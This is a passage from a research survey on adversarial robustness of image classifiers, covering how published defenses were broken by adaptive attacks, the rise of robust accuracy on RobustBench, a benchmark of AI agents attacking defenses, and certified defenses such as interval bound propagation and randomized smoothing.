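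They had wrongly assumed that attacks using gradients are always stronger than attacks that use only a model's outputs, even on a function this jagged. They ran their gradient attacks for just 20 to 40 steps, and the only attacks without gradients that they tried used images prepared on a separately trained copy, which often transfer poorly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted versions of the image at each of 100 steps. This took two million gradients per image and reduced accuracy to 0.16 percent. Adversarial training would have worked better without the unusual layers.

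The designers of another defense misread a warning sign in their own results. They trained a group of networks, each of which answered a yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether its class was in a certain half of the list. Each class had its own pattern of correct answers, and the defense chose the class whose pattern was closest. They hoped that an attacker could not flip enough answers at once, just as an error-correcting code can recover a message when a few bits are wrong. They reported a robust accuracy of 57 percent at the usual budget.

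The paper also reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is half the brightness range. No classifier can be that accurate, because an attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same flat grey square. The classifier must then give every picture the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right only about 10 percent of the time. The designers saw accuracy fall as the budget grew and took this as evidence that their gradients were sound, but they should have asked why it stayed so far above 10 percent.

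Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which squeezed each network's score into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms and exponentials in turn. Mathematically, these steps largely cancel out, but rounding errors ruined the gradient. Removing the unnecessary steps and changing the loss brought accuracy below 20 percent. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels separately, with five random starts for each. Counting an image as broken if any of the 45 runs succeeded at any step brought accuracy below 5 percent.

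Some defenses failed for reasons other than bad gradients. *The Odds are Odd* tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how the scores changed. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or unusually far past it, and both kinds react to noise in recognizable ways. The paper reported a 71.4 percent detection rate at the usual perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attack copy the scores of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged out the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images, fewer than it wrongly flagged among ordinary images.

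Carlini, who worked on both studies, had expected to find better defenses. In his 2020 blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, he wrote that they were still failing in the same ways, even though many of the papers argued at length that their results did not come from obfuscated gradients. He gave three reasons. Testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people without a background in security. Each major conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defenses, more than the few expert reviewers could check. And designers who break their own defense after six months of work have nothing to publish.

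### What a standard test caught, and what it missed

AutoAttack gave designers less control over how their defenses were tested. Croce and Hein used it to re-examine 49 published models, and 8 of them lost more than 30 points of robust accuracy.

AutoAttack's results also changed which ideas seemed promising. The 2017 model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04 percent on CIFAR-10 and scored 44.04 percent under AutoAttack. Eight other models had higher reported accuracy but scored lower than it did under AutoAttack. The model with the highest reported figure, 68.7 percent, scored 36.45 percent, so anyone who chose a method to build on by its published accuracy would have started with one less robust than the 2017 model.

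Several of these eight models used variants of adversarial training, so training on altered images did not guarantee that a reported score was accurate. The model with a reported accuracy of 68.7 percent kept a similar 71.40 percent when the attack maximized the usual cross-entropy loss, but only 37.54 percent when it maximized the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein also tested randomized defenses, averaging 20 gradients at each step of the attack. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points. One of these defenses, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its robust accuracy fell from 40.8 to 18.2 percent without adversarial training and from 52.8 to 26.3 percent with it.

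A fixed test can still miss weaknesses that are specific to one design. Some of the clearest examples on RobustBench are extra parts added to a network that was already robust, because the leaderboard lists the original network too:

| Added part | Original network | With the part, AutoAttack | With the part, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (largest version) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
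| MeanSparse (second version) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to make the network more robust when tested with AutoAttack, but when the attack was adapted to the added component, each modified network scored lower than the network it was built from.

MeanSparse sets internal values that are close to their average to exactly that average, to try to erase an attacker's small changes. This also erases the gradient there, but BPDA restores it. The neural ODE block follows a differential equation that should pull slightly different inputs toward the same result. The attackers didn't need a gradient through this block. They made adversarial examples on the original network, and many of them also fooled the defended one.

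The version of k-Winners-Take-All on the leaderboard has fallen furthest, from the 52.4 percent that its designers reported to 7.40.

### The pattern since 2024

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that needed no adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and gives them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores and uses one of the highest for each class (the third highest in the released code), so that an attacker cannot succeed by fooling only one or two layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100.

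One result also gave reason to hope that these gradients were sound. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient toward a class, a recognizable picture of that class appeared. Attacks on robust networks often produce recognizable features, while attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its official code and attacked it on 100 test images from each dataset. They first checked the original evaluation by changing the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60 percent of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

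| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from crafting the adversarial images on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax. Most of the apparent robustness came from CrossMax's effect on the gradient. None of the attack techniques was new. The recognizable pictures were real, but they were not evidence of robustness.

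An earlier version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero because its attack changed the images more than the rules allowed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the error to the way the attack ran in rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change could be nearly 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty, which anyone can see. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and corrected their figures. They now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

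Fort also tested a stronger version of the defense, using all 54 layers of a larger network, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100 under an attack that stayed within the budget. If that figure holds, it is about the same as the 18.95 percent that the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model of Rice and colleagues scored under AutoAttack, and less than half of the original claim.

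Diffusion-based purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The defense adds some noise to the input to drown out those changes, then cleans the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise in many small steps. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried the same thing with earlier generators. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports a robust accuracy of 71.29 percent for DiffPure, the best-known diffusion version, under a form of AutoAttack for randomized models. That would place it close to the best adversarially trained networks. But the method combines randomness with a long computation, two of the features that spoil gradients, so the figure is less trustworthy than a similar one for a plain network.

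The same paper, from September 2026, introduces a defense with an even higher score. Its units behave like coupled oscillators. Each has a direction that rotates over time, and neighbouring units pull one another towards the same direction, which may stop a small disturbance from growing. Without adversarial training, the network first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then learns to classify. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.63 percent under the randomized AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 86.81 percent. The most robust model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent.

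The paper's own tests give reason to doubt this figure. The researchers made adversarial examples on an ordinary network with a different design and tried them on the oscillator network. Such borrowed examples are usually a weak attack, yet they reduced accuracy to 70.59 percent, six points lower than AutoAttack did with full access to the network. This result is one of the warning signs from 2018, and it means the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59 percent, below the leader on RobustBench.

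The prediction stage also helps less under the borrowed examples, adding only 3.54 points compared with 11.65 under AutoAttack. Other checks gave the expected results. An attack that uses only the model's outputs did worse than AutoAttack, and PGD did better with more steps. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may lower the score. Nobody appears to have published an attack designed for this network yet, and until someone does, it is too early to call the network an advance over adversarial training.

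### Can AI agents do the breaking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one must be tailored to its defense. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can now do this work. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and found 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 from a self-study course in which experts had rewritten known defenses to make them easy to analyse.

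*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break defenses. For each defense, an agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. It succeeds if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. In the final version of the paper, a group of agents together broke 87 percent of the course exercises but only 37 percent of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4, the newer of the two models compared, broke 79 percent of the exercises, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent. The gap was much wider on the real defenses, where Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13 percent.

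An earlier version of the paper shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defenses at the time, got 31 of the 51 running in a form it could attack. It obtained gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13, and broke 11 with a many-step attack. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Obfuscated gradients also stopped some attacks at a late stage. The agent never worked out how to repair a gradient that existed but was no use for the attack.

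These scores measure the agents more than the defenses. An agent may fail to break a defense that isn't robust, and even a successful attack isn't conclusive, because some of the implementations were simplified. A perfect score may also be impossible. The 2017 adversarially trained model still classifies 44.04 percent of images correctly under attack, compared with about 87 percent of clean images, so even a sound attack would fall just short of halving its accuracy.

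The results could also overstate the agents' ability, because some of the attacks were already public and the models may have seen them in training. But success rates hardly changed when the researchers gave the agents the published attack papers. All of these results are from 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since, so 37 percent is probably well below what they could do now. No scores for 2026 models seem to have been published.

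### What the broken defenses were still worth

Some defenders reply that a broken defense can still have value. Fort makes a version of this argument about the successful attacks on his own defense. One attack changed the network's label from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". He showed the altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, and most people agreed with the new ones. If an attack has made a house look like a road, it seems wrong to count the new label as a mistake. This is a fair objection to how the field measures robustness, but two pictures and a short list of labels can't show how often attacks have this effect. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their altered images had recognizable features of the new class and others did not.

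The attackers still see some value in the methods they defeated. Zhang and colleagues think the multi-resolution method is useful for visualizing what a network has learned and for generating images. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may still add robustness in another form, but that someone would have to show this with a strong attack. ME-Net may be an example, since it kept 18.2 percent accuracy without adversarial training under an attack that reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero.

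A defense may also work against a weaker attacker. The designers of the input transformations told Athalye and colleagues that their method might hold up better if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt each picture from patches of other images. Carlini would like conferences to accept more papers that make such limited claims. He thinks that reviewers expected a defense to work against every kind of attacker, and that the papers claiming this were wrong.

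An idea that fails early can still work later. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers had tried adversarial training and wrongly dismissed it before Mądry and colleagues made it work with a stronger attack.

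## How far has robust accuracy risen since 2017, and what drove the gains?

Adversarially trained networks have set every CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench. The record for robust accuracy began at 44.04 percent, with the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues, and has stood at 73.71 percent since April 2024. Clean accuracy rose too, from 87.14 to 93.68 percent.

| First released | What was new | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
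|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| January 2019 | The TRADES loss | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| May 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Larger network, better tuning | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Patches of one image pasted into another | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
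| February 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| August 2023 | Redesigned network | RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| April 2024 | 300 million generated images, longer training | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

WRN stands for WideResNet, a common network design. In a name such as WRN-28-10, the first number is the network's depth in layers and the second is how many times as wide its layers are as those of the basic version. A WRN-28-10 has 36 million weights and a WRN-70-16 has 267 million. The table leaves out a few small or short-lived records, such as 60.04 percent in 2020.

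The record for robust accuracy rose by about 6.6 percentage points a year from June 2017 to October 2020, and by about 2.2 points a year from then until April 2024. Nobody has beaten it on the leaderboard since. When Bunzel counted the entries in July 2026, the newest was from 2024.

Percentage points become harder to gain as accuracy rises, because fewer errors remain, so the pace can also be measured by the share of remaining errors eliminated each year. That share halved, from about 14 percent in the first period to about 7 percent in the second, whereas the annual gain in points fell by two thirds.

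### Better recipes and more photographs

The nine-point gain from the 2017 model to TRADES came mostly from early stopping. The next gain came from extra data that Carmon and colleagues (2019) used in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They added 500,000 unlabeled photographs from the same large web collection as CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier predicted a label for each photograph, and adversarial training treated the predictions as correct. The record rose by 6.45 points, even though the new network was shallower than the one used for TRADES.

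Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, raised robust accuracy by another 6.34 points without a new method. They tested existing choices systematically and settled on larger networks, a smoother activation function (the formula each unit applies to its output), and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. They also kept the extra photographs.

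Their RobustBench entries can be used to estimate how much each change helped. On a WRN-28-10, the design Carmon and colleagues had used, the new recipe raised robust accuracy from 59.53 to 62.76 percent, a gain of 3.2 points. Moving to a WRN-70-16 added another 3.1 points. Without the extra photographs, the larger network scored 57.14 percent, 8.7 points lower. These are comparisons between leaderboard entries, not controlled experiments, so other settings may also have differed.

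Without the photographs, the larger network added little robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues got 56.82 percent from a WRN-34-20 and 57.14 percent from the much deeper WRN-70-16, a difference of 32 test images.

In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues raised the record by 0.69 points in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. They cut a rectangle out of one training image and pasted it into another, which gives the network more varied images to learn from. Unlike the blending that Rice and colleagues had tried, this mixing helped when combined with weight averaging.

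### Generated images

Rebuffi and colleagues also tried replacing the extra photographs with a million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. A WRN-70-16 trained this way scored 64.20 percent, compared with 66.56 percent with the extra photographs and 57.14 percent for the 2020 network that had neither.

A generator can help even if it was trained only on images that were also available to the classifier, because a network overfits less easily when it keeps getting new images. Wu, Song and colleagues give this explanation in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), and add that better generators help because their images are more like the test images.

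Later teams used more generated images, then better ones. The robust accuracies below are for networks of the same design trained with a million generated images, with 100 million (Gowal and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*), and with images from a newer diffusion model (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*).

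| Network | 1 million images, early 2021 | 100 million images, late 2021 | Better generator, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% | not listed |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% | 67.31% (20 million) |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% | 70.69% (50 million) |

Training on a hundred times as many images raised robust accuracy by 1.8 to 2.7 points, though some of that gain may have come from longer training. Wu and colleagues list 800 epochs for the earlier WRN-70-16 and 2,000 for the later one. A better image generator then added 4.6 points on the WRN-70-16 with half as many images. The number of epochs and the batch size stayed the same, so most of this gain probably came from better images.

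The cleanest measurement of what generated images contribute comes from an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained one network design ten times for 1,000 epochs, changing only the share of generated pictures in the training mix. They measured robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
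| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The generated images raised robust accuracy by about 17 points, and a network trained on no real photographs did almost as well as the best mixture. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer, which overfits small datasets easily, so the gain would probably be smaller for a WideResNet. Early stopping, which they did not use, would have helped the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

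The top 37 entries on the leaderboard all use extra photographs or generated images, either directly or through a network they build on. One of them, a small network called PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50 percent with generated images. The best entry trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, from 2024, scores 58.09 percent. That is less than one point above the 57.14 percent that Gowal and colleagues reached in October 2020 under the same limit.

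### Network design and scale

Changing the network has usually helped less. In August 2023, Peng and colleagues reworked the WideResNet's layers in *Robust Principles* and trained the new network on the same 50 million generated images for the same number of epochs. The record rose from 70.69 to 71.07 percent, a gain of 38 test images.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) changed several things at once and gained 2.64 points. According to Wu and colleagues, Bartoldson's team used 300 million unique images instead of 50 million and trained for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000, on a somewhat larger network. The team's generator was also better, with an FID of 1.65 compared with 1.824 for the one used in 2023. FID measures how far generated images differ from real ones. The leaderboard doesn't show how much each change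 contributed.

A vision transformer by Wu and colleagues has since reached a robust accuracy of 74.97 percent under AutoAttack, 1.26 points above the leaderboard's record, with a clean accuracy of 95.76 percent. They published the result at a conference in 2025, but it is not on RobustBench. The model is a plain network, so its score is more believable than similar claims for unusual defenses.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, here two pixels wide, and combines information from all of them. Earlier attempts to make transformers robust on CIFAR-10 had done poorly, and the best one listed from 2022 has a robust accuracy of 57.58 percent. Wu and colleagues used the 2023 generated images and changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The new optimizer raised their smaller transformer's clean accuracy to 94.35 percent, from 75.06 percent with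 the optimizer WideResNets normally use, but made almost no difference to a WideResNet.

They also separated the effects of size and training time:

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
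| Larger transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

With the same training images and number of epochs, the larger transformer beat the WRN-70-16 by about 1.5 points. Training it five times as long added another 2.8 points. The smaller transformer slightly outperformed the WRN-70-16 with a third of the weights and a little over half the computation per image.

### How much came from new ideas?

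The leaderboard record has risen by 29.67 points since 2017. The comparisons above allow a rough division of that total:

| Source of the gain | June 2017 to October 2020 | October 2020 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, tuning and network design | 12.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Extra or better training images | 6.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Larger networks | 3.1 points | none measured separately |
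| More images, size and training time together | none | 2.6 points |
| Total | 21.8 points | 7.8 points |

Better methods produced more than half of the gain in the first period, although much of that came from early stopping, which researchers could already have used in 2017. In the second period, about six sevenths of the gain came from images and scale.

The division depends on the order in which the changes happened. The extra photographs get 6.5 points here because the record rose by that much when Carmon and colleagues introduced them, but they were worth 8.7 points on the larger network a year later. Whether generated images count as data or as an idea is also debatable. Using them to train a classifier was a new and productive idea in this field, but the 2023 record, the largest rise since 2020, depended on a better generator developed by researchers working on image generation.

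### CIFAR-100

The record on CIFAR-100 rose in a similar way. On RobustBench, the best entry from 2019 scores 28.42 percent. Gowal and colleagues reached 36.88 percent in October 2020 with extra photographs, and Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 42.66 percent in February 2023 with generated images, which still leads the table of 38 models. Between those two results, the record rose about 2.5 points a year, close to the pace on CIFAR-10 after 2020.

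The gains also came from similar sources. In the 2020 work, the extra photographs raised a WRN-70-16's robust accuracy from 30.03 to 36.88 percent. A million generated images brought the same design to 34.64 percent in 2021, and 50 million better ones brought it to 42.66 percent. With the newer images, going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 added 3.9 points.

Wu and colleagues report 44.07 percent for their larger transformer, again above the leaderboard's record. But their smaller one reached 42.74 percent, so using three and a half times as many weights and training for three times as many epochs together added only 1.3 points.

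### ImageNet

The effect of scale is clearer on ImageNet, where one team went far beyond every leaderboard entry in network size, number of photographs and length of training.

In Bunzel's July 2026 count, the most robust ImageNet entry scores 62.12 percent at the usual budget of 4/255. It adds the MeanSparse step to Swin-L, a large transformer. Earlier work had reported 59.6 percent for a Swin-L without MeanSparse. The 62.12 percent figure comes from AutoAttack and may be too high, since attacks adapted to MeanSparse erased its apparent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

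Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0 percent robust accuracy in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), using a transformer with about one billion weights trained on more than a billion web images. This was 11.4 points above the best previous result and well above every entry in Bunzel's count. It took about twelve times as much computation as the previous best.

Training at this size with the usual method would have taken about 250 times the computation of the previous best. To avoid that, the team first trained on shrunken images, mostly with a one-step attack, then trained much more briefly on full-size images with three-step PGD. In a test on a smaller network, halving the images' width and height in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

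Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the training objective also had to change. A language network turned each caption into a list of numbers. The attack altered each image to make the image network's list match the caption's less closely, and the image network learned to produce a matching list from the altered image.

Wang and colleagues also varied the network, the data and the training time in turn. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size. Robust accuracy here is under 20-step PGD, and computation is relative to the first row:

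| Network | Training images | Images processed in first stage | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 256 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 256 million | 3 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 256 million | 11 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 3 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 7 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 16 | 60.5% |
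| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation but added only 0.2 points. With ten times as many different photographs, the same change added 2.2 points. The larger set also improved ViT-L by 1.4 points without extra computation, because the network processed the same number of images with fewer repeats. In the CIFAR-10 entries from 2020, larger networks also gained little until they had more images to learn from.

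Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were leveling off at the largest scale they tried. Their biggest model also did better against attacks it had not trained on, with robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget 14.2 points above the previous best for a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

Network design seems to have mattered more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that it helps to replace the first layer of a modern network, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few ordinary convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it. The benefit was mainly against attacks other than ℓ∞ ones. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a mid-sized network with this change scored 56.3 percent under the ℓ∞ budget and 49.4 percent under an ℓ2 budget. A similar network without it, trained by another team,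 scored 55.8 and 44.7 percent.

### Is this a plateau?

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has had no new record since April 2024, but it has had almost no new entries either. It had 95 rows in early 2024 and 99 in April 2026, including one for an ordinary network. The four additions came from just two papers, by Bartoldson and colleagues and by the designers of MeanSparse, and all four rank in the top seven. Sorted by the publication year that RobustBench gives, the 98 robust models divide as follows:

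| Year | Models listed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 18 |
| 2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 23 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 0 |

The leaderboard's record has been flat since 2024 partly because some better models have not been submitted. Wu and colleagues reported such models on the CIFAR sets, as did Wang and colleagues on ImageNet.

The record has also stalled before. It stayed at 66.56 percent from March 2021 to February 2023, while 17 models dated 2022 joined the list. The better generator then raised it by more than four points.

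Fewer submissions are a less likely explanation for the slowdown after 2020, which began while researchers were still submitting many models. The gains since then have also required more data and training. Bartoldson and colleagues used six times as many images and five times as many epochs as the 2023 model to gain about three points, and Wu and colleagues also needed 10,000 epochs to surpass that result. The evidence suggests that progress is slow and takes increasing resources, but not that robust accuracy has a fixed ceiling near 74 percent.

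Many newer papers don't help settle the question, because they test small networks without extra images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that rescales a network's internal signals and compares it with seven earlier add-ons. The module raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28 to 47.28 percent, the best result of the eight. Under 20-step PGD, the gain had looked like 9.5 points. For comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with generated images scores 55.54 percent on RobustBench.

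*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 42.43 percent robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10, about 25 points below the best leaderboard entry with that design. It aimed to make low-compute, one-step training reliable. At a larger perturbation budget of 12/255, two older one-step methods fell to zero robust accuracy, while the new one kept 32.13 percent. Both papers improve results for people with little computing power, but neither tests whether a large network trained on the best data could beat the record.

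## Have defenses with mathematical guarantees done better?

A certified defense can prove, for a particular image, that no change within the budget will alter the classifier's answer, so a better attack can't overturn the result later. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy that a weak attack can't inflate, so it gives a cleaner measure of how fast the field has progressed.

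Certified accuracy can come very close to accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that was trained for provable robustness. At the usual budget of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24 percent and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt. But its clean accuracy is just 44.73 percent.

Proving that an ordinary adversarially trained network is robust is much harder. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a modern verification program for up to 600 seconds per image on a network that kept 41.62 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The program certified none of the first 500 test images. The network may well be robust on many of them, but nobody can prove it with a reasonable amount of computation. Researchers therefore train networks in ways that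 make the proof easier.

### Interval bound propagation

The proof method that needs the least computation for these networks is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range that each brightness value may take, such as 92 to 108, and computes the range of possible outputs for every unit in the first layer. Those ranges become the inputs to the second layer, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

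IBP finds a unit's highest output by taking the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. It finds the lowest output by using the opposite ends. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so any negative end of the range becomes zero.

Together the ranges form a box that contains every output the attacker could cause, along with many that can't occur. In a simplified example without the ReLU, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a = x₁ + x₂ and another computes b = x₁ − x₂, so each lies between −2 and 2. The correct class leads its rival by a + b + 3. Since a + b equals 2x₁, the lead is really between 1 and 5, so the classifier is always right.

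IBP keeps only the ranges of a and b, so the lowest lead it can calculate is −2 − 2 + 3 = −1, and the proof fails. This calculation treats a and b as if they could both be −2 at the same time, but when a is −2, both inputs are −1 and b is 0.

The error compounds with depth. If a network kept adding and subtracting pairs of values this way, the ranges would be twice as wide as necessary after two layers, four times as wide after four, and 32 times as wide after ten.

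Certified training deals with this by computing the loss from the worst ends of the score ranges instead of from an attacked image, so the network learns weights that keep the boxes narrow. Many weights that would classify well don't keep them narrow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a well-tuned IBP network with a clean accuracy of 48.51 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.28 percent at 8/255.

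Tighter boxes would seem to be the obvious improvement, but training with them has usually given worse results. One explanation is that tighter methods make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimize. Recent methods instead mix the two kinds of training:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss on an attacked image) + α · (IBP loss)

α sets how much weight the proof gets. Melis and colleagues also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher, and the first term rewards the new network for giving the same output on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. After training, a slower, more precise verifier does the final check.

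### The record at 8/255

Apart from the first row, which comes from RobustBench, these CIFAR-10 results are from the comparison by Melis and colleagues:

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Provable network on RobustBench | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| 2026 | CC-Dist (De Palma) | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |

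SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any brightness value. If no brightness value changes by more than 8/255, the correct class's score can fall by at most 8/255 and a rival's can rise by at most 8/255, so a lead of more than 16/255 proves that no such change can alter the classification. Adding generated training images raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78 percent, according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). Both of the 2026 methods are well below that.

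Certified accuracy at this budget has therefore risen by less than ten points since 2020, and by only 3.6 points for ReLU networks. Over roughly the same period, the best accuracy under attack rose from about 60 to 73.71 percent. Faulty evaluation can't explain the slow progress of certified training, but network size might, since the two 2026 methods used a network with seven layers.

The teacher in the AD-CERT experiment has the same design as the certified network, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of provability from the effect of scale. The teacher kept 41.99 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36.69 percent for the certified network, of which 35.84 percent was proven. Making this network provable therefore reduced its accuracy under attack by about five points and its clean accuracy by 20. The verifier missed at most one point of robust accuracy. The 32-point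 gap between the teacher and the leaderboard record came from larger networks, more images and better training.

It isn't clear that certified training would benefit as much from scale as adversarial training does. Generated images added only 1.4 points to SortNet's certified accuracy, whereas a WRN-70-16 trained with generated images scored 13.6 points higher under attack than one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

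### Randomized smoothing

Another method provides a guarantee without examining the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to turn any classifier into a certified one by adding random noise. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

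Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the guarantee as follows:

certified ℓ2 radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 0.99 into 2.33, because 99 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33, and it turns 0.01 into −2.33.

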